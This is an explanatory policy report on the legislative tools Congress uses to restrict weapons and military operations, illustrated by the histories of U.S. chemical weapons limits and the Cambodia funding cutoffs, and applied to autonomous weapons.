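# How Congress Has Limited Weapons and Military Practices, and Which Tools Could Bind Autonomous Weapons

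## The tools Congress has, and how to judge whether they worked

The United States Congress decides what the armed forces may buy, what they may spend and, within disputed limits, what they may do. Since 1969 it has used those powers against nerve gas, the bombing of Cambodia, tests of anti-satellite missiles, landmines, brutal interrogation and, most recently, weapons that choose their own targets. It seldom passes a separate law to do this, and many of the limits are single clauses in two very long bills that Congress writes each year for the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. A clause may be only two lines long, and a few words in it can determine whether it is binding.

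### Two laws, one of which has the money

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defense policy and approves programs, with an amount for each. The money itself comes from a separate appropriations act, usually for one fiscal year (FY), which runs from October 1 to September 30. The draft FY2027 defense bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would provide it with the words "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury", followed by a list that begins with about $56 billion for Army personnel. The NDAA has no equivalent sentence, so a program that Congress has authorized but not funded has no money to spend.

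The yearly cycle starts around February, when the president sends Congress a budget request. The Armed Services Committees of the House and Senate hold hearings and draft the NDAA, each chamber passes a version, and negotiators settle on one text that both chambers must approve before it goes to the president. The FY2025 act was the 64th in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and the FY2026 act followed.

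The act passes reliably for several reasons. The Defense Department is one of the few agencies that still gets a yearly authorization, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group. Many of the powers in the act expire on September 30, which gives the Pentagon and its allies in Congress a reason to finish the next one. And because everyone expects the bill to pass, members add policies that would never reach a vote alone. The FY2025 act ran to 794 pages. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills left and count nearly two dozen provisions on artificial intelligence in the FY2026 act.

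Appropriations are much less dependable. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that in FY2025 the military spent an entire year under a continuing resolution, a stopgap that extends earlier funding, for the first time in its history. The committee's draft for FY2027 is dated November 15, 2026, six weeks into the year it would fund. Anyone hoping to limit a weapon therefore chooses between the authorization bill, which will almost certainly pass, and the appropriations bill, which provides the money.

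### The tools, with their wording

The most familiar tool is the funding limitation, a clause that bars spending for a stated purpose. Congress put one for Somalia into the FY1995 defense appropriations act: "None of the funds appropriated in this act may be used" to keep American troops there continuously after September 30, 1994, except to protect U.S. personnel. The clause restricted funding without ordering the troops home.

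Congress can withhold part of an account until the Pentagon does something, a restriction congressional staff call a fence. A typical clause might read: "Not more than 75 percent of the funds for this program may be obligated until the Secretary submits the test plan." A fence is a poor way to stop a program permanently. It works best when Congress wants a document or a decision, because the officials who must provide it also want the remaining 25 percent of the funds.

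A certification is a formal statement that some condition is met, as in "No funds may be obligated until the President certifies that the system is safe." In 1976 Congress wrote an unusually strict version for Angola. It banned military aid to any group there. To resume aid, the president had to certify to Congress that it was important to national security, and Congress then had to pass a new law. More commonly, the certification itself releases the money, so the clause is only as strong as the official's reluctance to sign something false or embarrassing.

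A waiver is a power to set a requirement aside, as in "The President may waive this section if the national security interests of the United States so require." Congress can limit that power. After capping U.S. forces in NATO countries in the 1980s, Congress lowered the cap but let the president exceed it, up to 311,855 people, by notifying Congress that national security required it. Agency policies can include waivers too. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, but lets the deputy secretary waive that review in cases of "urgent military need".

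A sunset is a date on which a law expires. The section requiring the Pentagon to send Congress a yearly report on its autonomous weapons, for example, "shall terminate on December 31, 2029." Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset of one or two years for any detailed rule on such weapons, so that Congress has to revisit the rule before it becomes outdated. The drawback is that the rule lapses if Congress does nothing, whereas a law without a sunset normally stays in force.

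Reporting mandates require the Pentagon to inform Congress on a schedule or after an event. A model clause reads, "Not later than 30 days after issuing a waiver, the Secretary shall notify the congressional defense committees." Congress enacted such a requirement for waivers of Directive 3000.09 in the FY2026 NDAA. These reports inform Congress but do not restrict the military, and Basumallik and colleagues find gaps in the information Congress receives. The Pentagon need not send an update when a waiver outlasts its expected term. In the same act, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. Three months after that deadline, no public material showed whether the committee existed, and Congress had not required anyone to announce it.

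A permanent prohibition, such as "Hereafter, no member of the armed forces may carry out such a test," has no end date. It remains in force until Congress amends or repeals it. In 1915 Congress limited Army tours in the Philippines to two years, except in emergencies. It amended the rule in 1934, then repealed it in 1945 and asked for twice-yearly reports instead.

Last, Congress can attach a criminal penalty, which applies to the individual and not the department. A typical clause, in the Antideficiency Act, provides that an offender "shall be fined not more than $5,000", imprisoned for up to two years, or both. That act enforces every funding limitation.

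### Which money, and which verb

Two clauses can look alike and cover very different sums. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Limit Military Operations* (2013) ranks the usual phrasings by reach:

| Wording | Money it covers |
|---|---|
| "funds appropriated in this act" | Only the money in that act. The Pentagon may still pay from another act or fund. |
| "in this act or any other act" | Money from every appropriations act. |
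| "notwithstanding any other provision of law, no funds" | All of the above, plus money that other statutes make available, including through transfers between accounts. |

House rules push drafters toward the weakest version of a spending limit. They forbid "legislation" (a change to existing law) in a general appropriations bill, but allow a limit on money in the bill itself. If the clause extends to other acts, gives an official a new duty, or makes money depend on an "unless" or "until" condition that no law already requires, any member can raise a point of order. If the chair agrees, the clause is removed. The Senate has a similar rule with a looser exception. Leaders can arrange to waive these rules and often do, but a member without their help is limited to a narrow clause. That clause also lapses with the fiscal year unless it contains a word such as "hereafter", which members can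 also object to. Broad and lasting limits fit more easily in the NDAA.

The activity a ban names matters as much as the money it restricts. A weapon moves through research, development, testing, purchase, fielding and use, and a ban on one stage leaves the others open. Under Directive 3000.09, "formal development" of a major program begins only at Milestone B, a decision point that comes after the early technology work. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. If Congress borrowed those terms without redefining them, a ban on formal development would still allow laboratory work, and a ban on fielding would allow any number of prototypes. A ban on developing a weapon might not stop the Pentagon from buying a finished one. A ban on use is the most complete because it covers weapons already in the arsenal, but it is also the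 kind presidents contest hardest.

### The quarrel over command

The Constitution divides military power between Congress and the president but does not define the boundary between them. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support armies, to maintain a navy and to make rules for both. It also prohibits spending Treasury money without an appropriation. Article II makes the president commander in chief.

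A few Supreme Court cases supply most of the terms for arguing about whether Congress can limit how the president uses the military. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. The president's orders also covered ships sailing from those ports, and a captain seized one he believed was doing so. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court upheld damages for the owners. It reasoned that the seizure might have been lawful if Congress had not legislated, but that the president was bound by the law Congress had passed. In *Fleming v. Page* (1850), Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that the president may direct the forces "placed by law at his command" and employ them as he thinks most effective. Supporters of congressional limits quote the first part of that statement, and supporters of presidential power quote the second.

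In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman, who had seized private steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard test of presidential power. That power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. It is at its "lowest ebb" when the president defies a statute, and the president then wins only if the power belongs to the president alone.

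*Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017), a memorandum for members of Congress, presents arguments for and against treating the choice of weapon as part of that exclusive core. Those who favor Congress argue that because it could decline to create a nuclear force, it can also create one with conditions attached. Their opponents compare a ban on using a weapon to an order moving a unit from one hill to the next, which nearly everyone agrees is for the commander to decide. The early French cases do not settle the question, because those statutes limited which ships the Navy could seize, not which weapons it could use.

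In 1972, the Senate debated a proposal to forbid the first use of nuclear weapons without Congress's consent. Senator Jacob Javits said Congress could "prevent a weapon from going to the arsenal" but might not be able to tell the president how to use it once it was there. The Senate rejected the proposal 68 to 10. Mulligan similarly finds that ending production through the budget seems well within Congress's power, while limits on using weapons already in stock remain an open question. This favors acting on a new kind of weapon before the military has it.

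Judges have offered little help, dismissing suits because the plaintiffs lacked standing (a personal injury that a court could remedy), because the dispute was not yet ripe, or because it was a "political question" for the elected branches. Members of Congress who sued over the 1999 air war in Yugoslavia failed on standing. A suit over a clause about a weapons program would probably meet the same obstacle, since misspent money injures nobody in particular. The lack of rulings favors the president less than it may seem to, because as of 2017 Mulligan had found no case in which a court struck down an act of Congress for intruding on the president's conduct of military operations.

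Some presidents have treated limits set by Congress as unconstitutional or merely advisory, often in a signing statement, the written comment a president issues on signing a bill. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, traces the broad view of presidential war powers to the period since the Korean War and argues that it has become a norm under which a president may invade a country without Congress's approval.

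### What Congress can enforce

Congress once had an easier way to control the powers it granted by statute. It could reserve the right to cancel particular uses of them by a resolution that never went to the president. The Supreme Court ended this "legislative veto" in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, holding that such a resolution has legal force only if both houses pass it and present it to the president. A dissenting justice listed nearly 200 provisions that the ruling would invalidate, including the part of the 1973 War Powers Resolution that let Congress recall troops by a vote of both houses without the president's approval.

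Congress therefore cannot approve a weapon and reserve the power to stop it later without a new law. If the president vetoes that law, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. Refusing money is easier in principle, because a majority in one house can decline to pass an appropriation and the president cannot force it to. In practice, the money for one weapon is part of a bill worth more than a trillion dollars, and few members will vote against that bill over one item. In 2007, President George W. Bush vetoed a war-funding bill that contained withdrawal deadlines for Iraq. The override failed, and Congress then passed the funding without the deadlines.

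The Antideficiency Act enforces funding limitations by forbidding officials to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated. When Congress bars spending for a purpose, the amount available is zero, so any spending on it breaks the law. The agency must immediately report a violation to the president and Congress, and the official responsible faces suspension, dismissal or, for a knowing and willful breach, prosecution. As of 2013, the Congressional Research Service knew of no prosecutions under the act. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2014 that the Pentagon had violated it in a prisoner exchange. In practice, the penalty is exposure and a damaged career, which may matter more to a budget officer than to a cabinet secretary.

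The act also cannot fix weaknesses in the clause it enforces. If the clause limits only funds in "this act", spending money from another act is not a violation. Outside money is harder to use, because an agency needs Congress's permission to add gifts or money from other sources to its budget. One old exception, the Feed and Forage Act, lets the Pentagon sign contracts before it has an appropriation, but only for supplies such as clothing, food, fuel and transport, not for weapons.

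### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Directive 3000.09 counts it as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. For example, an operator can select a particular ship or formation of tanks for a homing missile to attack, but "any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a selection. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for humans to approve. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so it may not apply to such software at all, no matter how much the software influences who is attacked.

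The directive does not ban any of these. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that this does not mean manual control of each attack. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how it is used, not only on its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but which operators run with a human approving each strike. A clause against buying "autonomous weapons" might not cover that drone, although a change of procedure could make it one. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so a statute that merely borrowed the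 directive's terms would rely on definitions the Pentagon can rewrite.

### Four questions for any law

*Did conduct change?* The evidence has to be something the military did or stopped doing, such as flying tests, destroying stocks or ending missions. A law that forbids something nobody was doing may still prevent it, but that is hard to show. The best sign is a program that ended after the Pentagon had asked for money for it.

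Restraint that follows a law may have other causes. A treaty may have required the same thing, the president may already have decided on it, or the services may never have wanted the weapon much. The order of events can help show whether the law mattered, as can the Pentagon's attitude, since officials rarely fight a clause that doesn't constrain them. The Congressional Research Service's survey of wars found that attempts to force a withdrawal against a president's wishes have generally failed unless Congress tied them to funding, which is one reason to expect some tools to work better than others.

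*Did it last?* Congress has to renew an annual clause every year, and negotiators can drop it with few people noticing. The harder test is whether a limit stays in force under a new president or during a new war.

*Was it evaded?* Officials can pay from another account, hand the work to another agency or a foreign partner, or read a key word narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration accepted that the War Powers Resolution limits unauthorized "hostilities" to 60 days, then argued that its continuing air attacks on Libya, some of them by drones, did not amount to hostilities. Members of Congress sued, but the court dismissed the case because they lacked standing and did not rule on the argument. This evasion was public, but evasion through secret programs can take years to surface, so a lack of known evasion is weaker evidence that a law worked if it passed in 2024 than if it passed in 1974.

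## Chemical weapons: disclosure, a production ban and a destruction order, 1969–2023

The United States destroyed the last chemical weapon in its stockpile in 2023, 54 years after Congress first limited such weapons. Congress used nearly every tool it has during that time. It started by demanding information, because in 1968 most members knew almost nothing about chemical weapons.

No American statute restricted chemical weapons at the time. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas in war, but the Senate had never ratified it. In *Military.com Doesn't Understand Chem-Bio Warfare*, the chemical weapons historian Al Mauroni strongly objects to journalists who call the arsenal of 1968 illegal, and he is right. The Army could make, store, test and dispose of nerve gas largely as it liked. Between 1961 and 1969, according to Smithsonian magazine's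 *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate*, the military dumped hundreds of thousands of tons of old chemical weapons in the ocean and kept no precise record of where.

### Dead sheep and a television program

On March 13, 1968, a jet sprayed 320 gallons of the nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground, the Army's test range in Utah. Less than 10 milligrams of VX can kill a person. The spray tanks malfunctioned and released some of the VX too high, and the wind carried it off the range. Thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, about 27 miles away. According to *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026), Dugway's officials denied for a week that they had tested anything, until Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document that described the flight. The Army then conducted an investigation that produced more than 1,000 pages, and conceded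 that there were probably traces of nerve agent in the area. It paid the main rancher $376,685 but never accepted fault.

Little else happened for almost a year. Then in February 1969 Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from New York, watched an NBC documentary about the sheep and realized he could not tell his wife anything about the weapons involved. On April 30 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman had to ask how much the program cost. McCarthy's own hearings began in May and exposed the Army's dumping of chemical weapons at sea, which it called CHASE, for "Cut Holes And Sink 'Em". In July a nerve-gas weapon leaked at an American base on Okinawa and injured 24 people. Japan's government had not known the weapons were there.

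In August Senator Thomas McIntyre proposed a set of limits in an amendment to the yearly defense bill. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supported the amendment. President Nixon signed the bill on November 19, 1969, and the limits became section 409 of Public Law 91-121.

### What section 409 required

A section of federal law required the secretary of defense to tell Congress twice a year how much the department had spent on chemical and biological agents, with a full explanation of each expenditure. The U.S. Army Chemical Materials Agency's *Public Laws Authorization and Appropriations Acts 1969-2007* (2006), a compilation that the Army made for its own use, reproduces the section.

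The section also barred the use of money from "this Act or any other Act" to test lethal agents in the open air in the United States, or to move them to or from a base there, unless the Pentagon met several conditions. The defense secretary had to find that the test or shipment was necessary for national security. The health secretary then had to receive the details and could ask the Surgeon General to review them, and the Pentagon had to adopt any precautions the review recommended. The Pentagon also had to give Congress 30 days' notice of a test and 10 days' notice of a shipment, and notify governors along the route. If a health recommendation would prevent the test, the president could override it but had to explain the decision to Congress.

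The Pentagon now had to notify the host country about weapons stored abroad, clearly a response to Okinawa. Another clause let the president suspend the whole section in any national emergency declared by Congress or the president. Truman's 1950 emergency proclamation for the Korean War was still formally in force, so the president could use this clause from the first day.

The section still allowed tests, but it required steps involving doctors, governors and Congress before each one. That seems to have been enough to end open-air testing of lethal agents in the United States, which stopped in 1969 and did not resume. Officials also took the section seriously on paper. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs*, a government document from November 1970, listed it first among the laws affecting the program.

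In August 1970 the Army sank a ship loaded with nerve-gas rockets off Florida. Congress tightened the rules that October by forbidding the disposal of any chemical or biological agent that the military had not first made harmless, except in an emergency that threatened human life. In January 1971 Congress refused to fund moving the Okinawa weapons to the United States. The Army instead shipped them to Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, where it later built its first full-scale destruction plant.

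In 1975 Congress cut the required spending reports from two a year to one, according to the United States Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (1994), the chapter that collects these laws. A later edition of the Code shows that Congress repealed the reporting requirement in February 1996 but left the rules on testing and transport in force. By then Congress had created a separate yearly report on defenses against chemical and biological attack.

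### Nixon and the germ weapons

Six days after signing section 409, Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely. Section 409 did not require him to give up any weapons, and the White House review behind the announcement had begun in the spring. Laird had asked for a review on April 30, the day Meselson testified.

When Nixon renounced biological weapons, the military lost a mature program. Tucker and Mahan conclude in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009) that both superpowers had advanced biological capabilities by the late 1960s. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapons. Nixon's science advisers countered that germs were slow, unpredictable and useless to a country with nuclear weapons, and nearly all of his other advisers agreed. They also agreed on keeping chemical weapons. Nixon kept them but promised not to use lethal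 or incapacitating ones first.

Congress contributed by making the subject embarrassing. At the deciding meeting Nixon remarked that public relations were "very important", and there would have been no public relations problem without the sheep deaths, the hearings and the press coverage. Nixon made the decision about the weapons, extended it to toxins in February 1970, and had the biological stockpile destroyed over the next three years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

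In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that Central Intelligence Agency employees had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after the president ordered its destruction. No statute set a penalty for disobeying the order.

### A shell with two canisters

The military's chemical stockpile consisted of "unitary" weapons, shells and bombs already filled with nerve gas. They leaked and were frightening to move. The Army therefore turned to binary weapons, which carry two less dangerous chemicals that form nerve gas only on the way to the target.

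The General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's auditor was then called, describes the Army's version, the 155-millimeter M687 artillery shell, in *Chemical Weapons* (1990). The shell held two canisters end to end, one containing a compound called DF and the other a mixture of alcohol and an amine. Firing the shell burst the thin discs between them, and the chemicals reacted in flight to make sarin. The Army planned to ship the shell with only one canister installed and store the other elsewhere, so that an accident or theft would not yield nerve gas. The Navy and Air Force wanted a bomb, Bigeye, that worked on the same principle and made VX.

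Supporters called binary munitions the safe replacement for a dangerous stockpile, while opponents saw them as new nerve gas that would be easier to deploy and therefore easier to use. The United States had made no chemical weapons since 1969, under a moratorium that rested on executive policy. In October 1975 Congress gave the moratorium some legal force by barring money from "this or any other Act" for producing lethal binary munitions unless the president certified that production was "essential to the national interest" and sent Congress a full report.

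The funding ban was about as broad as the drafters could make it, but the condition for lifting it was easy to meet. Ronald Reagan made the required certification in February 1982, and after that the only real obstacle to production was that Congress had to vote for the money.

### Refusing the money, 1981–1984

In its appropriations act for FY1982, Congress had already complained about the program's "rapidly escalating cost" and listed studies that it had ordered but never received, including one on the views of each NATO ally. The act limited money for binary weapons to research and development.

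Senate votes on producing chemical weapons were close. In May 1982, senators voted 49 to 45 to kill an amendment by Gary Hart that would have spent the production money on protective equipment instead, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 615* (1982). The House opposed production, and Congress did not approve the money that year.

In July 1983 Vice President George H. W. Bush broke a Senate tie to authorize $130 million for Bigeye bombs and nerve-gas shells. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas* reported that the House had refused such funding a month earlier. A compromise that became law in September let the Army build factories and buy components for the shell but forbade "actual production" before October 1985. It defined production as final assembly and filling, so the law allowed nearly every earlier step. It also required the military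 to disable one old shell for each new shell or bomb it made.

The appropriation came up separately in November, when senators refused by 48 to 46 to kill an amendment restoring $124 million for binaries, according to Voteview. The Senate then tied again, 46 to 46, and Bush again broke the tie in favor, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Cash for nerve gas*. House and Senate negotiators dropped the money anyway, leaving the Army authorized to buy parts for the shells but without funds to do so.

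In October 1984 Congress went further and banned the purchases outright for FY1985. The ban applied only to money authorized in the procurement title of that year's act, but it covered binary munitions, parts ordered far in advance, and "the establishment of a production base". For that year, it closed the 1983 loophole for components and factories.

Part of the resistance came from distrust of Bigeye. Members of Congress asked GAO whether the Pentagon had deliberately withheld information about the bomb's tests. In *Reporting on Chemical Testing of the Bigeye Binary Chemical Bomb* (1984), GAO recommended treating Bigeye as a major program, which would have brought closer monitoring and reporting, but the Pentagon refused.

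### The 1985 bargain

Congress stopped refusing to allow production of binary chemical weapons in 1985. A commission it had created alongside the FY1985 ban reported in favor of them. In May the Senate voted 50 to 46 against an amendment by David Pryor, who opposed the weapons (Voteview lists the amendment's purpose as promoting an international ban). The House accepted production with conditions. The defense authorization act of November 8, 1985, put the two parts of the deal in consecutive sections.

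Section 1411 let the military buy binary weapons if the president certified that the United States had a plan for deploying them in a crisis, developed with NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and had consulted the allies on it. The military could not assemble finished weapons before October 1, 1987, or at all if a verifiable treaty on them existed by then. After that date, the president had to certify that assembly was necessary for the security of the United States and in the interests of its allies, and that a plan for destroying the old weapons was ready. The Army then had to wait 60 days. The law also required the Pentagon to plan to store the two components in separate states.

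Section 1412 ordered the secretary of defense to destroy the existing stockpile by September 30, 1994. It tied the destruction to the purchase of binary weapons, and the secretary could hold back up to a tenth of the old weapons if the new ones came late. From then on, no federal agency could develop or acquire lethal chemical weapons other than binaries, except in small quantities for research and intelligence.

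Each side could defend the result, because opponents of nerve gas got an order to destroy far more of it than the Army was going to make, and supporters got the factories they wanted.

Six weeks later the opponents won stricter terms. An appropriations act in December rewrote section 1411 so that consulting NATO was no longer enough. NATO's North Atlantic Council now had to adopt a formal "force goal" for binaries, a target that members agree on for one another's forces. Congress had in effect made production depend on European governments, several of which faced voters furious about American weapons on their soil.

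NATO adopted the goal in May 1986, but through its Defense Planning Committee, made up of the countries in its military structure, rather than the council. The committee acted at the level of ambassadors, and the defense ministers "noted" the goal a week later. Reagan certified on July 29 that the conditions had been met. The statement preserved by the Reagan Library (1986) mentions "national statements and reservations" by the allies. The condition had delayed the program by several months and forced a public argument inside the alliance. But that November Congress changed the law to fit what NATO had done, passing what it called a technical amendment that replaced the council's name in the statute with the committee's.

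In August 1986 the House voted 210 to 209 to block all purchases of binary chemical weapons until October 1987, according to Voteview. The final law delayed only the Bigeye bomb, and purchases of the shell went ahead.

### Production, and a certification that worked

The president sent the last required certification, catalogued as *The binary chemical munitions program*. The Army began making binary shells in December 1987, ending an 18-year pause in chemical weapons production.

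By GAO's figures, Congress appropriated $224.2 million for the shell from FY1986 through FY1990, but the contractor making the canisters, Marquardt, delivered late year after year. The schedule for a new plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, which was to make a key ingredient, slipped from October 1989 to the end of August 1990. So Congress wrote another certification requirement into the FY1990 authorization act. Before spending that year's $47 million, the secretary of the Army had to certify that Marquardt was delivering fast enough to clear its backlog by October 1, 1990, that it had kept up the pace for at least three months, that the parts met specifications, and that the Pine Bluff lines worked. GAO had to report on the backlog every month and assess any certification within two weeks.

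This certification requirement held. By the end of June 1990, the Army recognized that Marquardt could not clear the backlog in time and that the Army therefore could not certify. Reagan's two national-interest certifications had gone through because a president who wants a weapon can easily judge it essential. The secretary of the Army, however, could not certify that canisters had arrived when GAO was counting them.

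Similar trouble arose with measurable conditions on the Bigeye bomb. Congress had held up purchases until it received a report comparing the bomb's operational test results with its requirements. GAO found in *Bigeye Bomb* (1989) that the Pentagon had tested for dangerous pressure buildup only once, had changed a requirement without explaining the change to Congress, and had classed several failures as "non-tests". The bomb never reached full production.

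Production stopped because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on June 1, 1990, to stop making chemical weapons. The defense secretary ended the shell program, withdrew a $74.3 million request for the next year, and asked to spend some of the blocked $47 million on keeping the production lines on standby. Congress deserves some credit too, because the Army might have had five more years to build a stockpile before the agreement if Congress had funded production in 1982. The Army still built a sizable stockpile, and the military later recycled more than 258,000 M687 shells.

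### A treaty and a crime

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. The treaty bans developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, including binary ones, and requires members to destroy those they have. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 to 26, and Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998.

That law added section 229 to the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon. The penalty is prison for any term of years, or life imprisonment or death if someone is killed. The law exempts officials and soldiers who are authorized to hold the weapons until they can be destroyed, but it has no general exemption for the armed forces. A soldier who used sarin on orders could be prosecuted personally, as could the officer who gave the order.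 A budget clause could not expose either of them to prosecution in this way.

The best-known case under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 involved a civilian, Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman charged with spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover a local assault of that kind. The law's definitions also leave out some uses of tear gas. Police may use it, and under an executive order that President Ford issued in 1975, the armed forces may use it in war for some defensive purposes, such as rescuing downed aircrews, with the president's advance approval.

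### Twenty-nine years late

The Army began destroying weapons at Johnston Atoll in June 1990. It had promised to finish the whole stockpile by 1994, but Congress repeatedly moved the date.

| When Congress or the treaty set the date | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 1985 act | September 30, 1994 |
| 1988 amendment | April 30, 1997 |
| 1991 amendment | July 31, 1999 |
| 1992 amendment | December 31, 2004 |
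| Chemical Weapons Convention, as extended | April 29, 2012 |
| Final date in US law | December 31, 2023 |

In April 2006 the Pentagon told Congress that it would miss even the extended treaty deadline. Costs rose with the delay. Congress appropriated $118.7 million for FY1987 to destroy the weapons and $1.28 billion for FY2007. The total reached roughly $40 billion, against a first estimate of under $2 billion.

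Congress itself caused a good part of the delay. Section 1412 required "maximum protection" for the public and workers, and a 1988 amendment barred equipment trials at most other sites until the Johnston Atoll plant had been shown to work. People living near the depots opposed incinerators, and Congress responded with citizens' commissions and a search for other ways to destroy the weapons. Residents also opposed shipping nerve gas by train, so in 1994 Congress banned moving stockpile weapons across state lines, and each state's weapons then had to be destroyed where they were. In 2006 Congress even delayed a plan to send neutralized VX waste from Indiana to New Jersey.

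In 1984 Congress barred the use of that year's military construction money for a destruction plant at the Lexington-Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, and prohibited bringing in weapons from elsewhere to be destroyed there. The depot's own nerve-gas rockets still had to be destroyed, and after 1994 they could not leave the state. Workers at Blue Grass destroyed the last rocket, which was also the last weapon in the declared American chemical stockpile, on July 7, 2023.

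Nobody lost a job or paid a fine under section 1412 for missing a deadline. The Antideficiency Act penalizes violations of a funding limitation, but an order to do something carries no such penalty, and the usual remedy for lateness was a later deadline. Money and persistence kept the work going. Section 1412 required a report every year and gave destruction its own budget account, separate from those of the services, so the Army could not easily divert the money to other needs such as tanks. Seven presidents carried out the order. An updated text of the 1985 act shows that the section was still law after the last rocket was destroyed.

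### Whether the military wanted them

The main reason to discount all this is that the armed forces may never have valued chemical weapons much. A Defense Department timeline, DENIX's *DoW Recovered Chemical Warfare Material (RCWM) Program*, describes chemical warfare in the 1960s as coming to seem "less than viable in the face of atomic weapons". It also records that the military destroyed a significant part of its old stockpile between 1972 and 1976, about a decade before Congress ordered it to destroy the rest. In 1973 the Army proposed abolishing its own Chemical Corps. In 1986 the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal* argued that only about 10 percent of the remaining old weapons were usable. The foundation wanted new binary weapons and so had reason to choose a low number, but if it was even roughly right, the Pentagon gave up little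 in the 1985 bargain.

The fight over binary chemical weapons is stronger evidence that Congress can block a program the executive branch wants. The Joint Chiefs had argued in 1969 for a larger chemical program. The Reagan administration repeatedly requested money for production, twice relied on the vice president's vote in the Senate, and pushed reluctant NATO allies into endorsing the program. Congress still blocked production for three budget years in a row. However, much of the enthusiasm seems to have come from civilian officials, and it faded quickly once the Soviet Union agreed to stop production.

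The evidence that Congress made a difference is stronger for the destruction order. Low demand for chemical weapons helps explain why the Pentagon accepted the order, but an unwanted stockpile can sit leaking in bunkers for decades because no service wants to spend its own budget on destroying it. Congress issued the order more than 11 years before the United States joined the treaty that required the same thing, and the first destruction plant was already running when negotiators finished the treaty's text.

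## Cutting off money for operations: Indochina and Nicaragua, 1970–1987

Congress can keep a nerve-gas factory from opening by refusing to fund it, but a military operation is harder to stop because the planes, the people and often the money are already in place. Congress cut off funds to try to stop operations in Cambodia in the early 1970s and in Nicaragua in the 1980s. The bombing of Cambodia ended on the date the law set. In Nicaragua, however, White House staff kept a guerrilla army supplied for two years with money that Congress had never appropriated.

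### Ground troops in Cambodia

On April 30, 1970, President Nixon sent American ground troops into eastern Cambodia. Senators John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, and Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, proposed to stop paying after July 1 for American troops and advisers there and for "any combat activity in direct support of Cambodian forces". The Senate adopted the proposal 58 to 37, but the House set it aside 237 to 153.

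A weaker Cooper–Church amendment became law on January 5, 1971, as section 7 of a foreign aid act. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations* reprints it. The section applied to money from "this or any other act" and barred using it "to finance the introduction of United States ground troops into Cambodia" or to provide advisers to Cambodian forces there. The Senate approved the final bill 41 to 20, and the House approved it by voice vote.

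The limit on funding ground troops in Cambodia applied to a great deal of money but restricted very little activity. It did not cover aircraft, so American planes kept bombing Cambodia for another two and a half years. The troops had left by June 30, 1970, six months before the limit took effect, and its text began "In line with the expressed intention of the President". It may have kept troops from going back, but nobody can show that Nixon meant to send them.

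Congress rejected nearly every broader limit. A proposal by Senators George McGovern and Mark Hatfield to withdraw from Vietnam by the end of 1971 lost 39 to 55 in 1970, and a new version lost 42 to 55 the next year. A proposed ban on bombing in Indochina and Thailand got 19 votes. In 1972 the Senate voted 49 to 47 to pay only for a withdrawal, provided that North Vietnam released its American prisoners, but House negotiators rejected the clause as unrelated to the bill. Congress did pass two amendments calling for withdrawal at "the earliest practicable date", but neither set a deadline or limited funding. It also repealed the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which had authorized the war, but the war continued for two more years.

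### August 15, 1973

The last American troops left Vietnam in March 1973 under a peace agreement, but American planes kept bombing the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist rebels. With the troops home, members of Congress could vote against the war without seeming to abandon anyone in the field. In June Congress added a ban to a supplemental spending bill. It prohibited using money from that bill or earlier acts for combat in, over or off the shores of Cambodia and Laos, with no grace period. The bill also blocked the Pentagon's plan to move $430 million out of other programs, partly to pay for bombing raids it had already flown.

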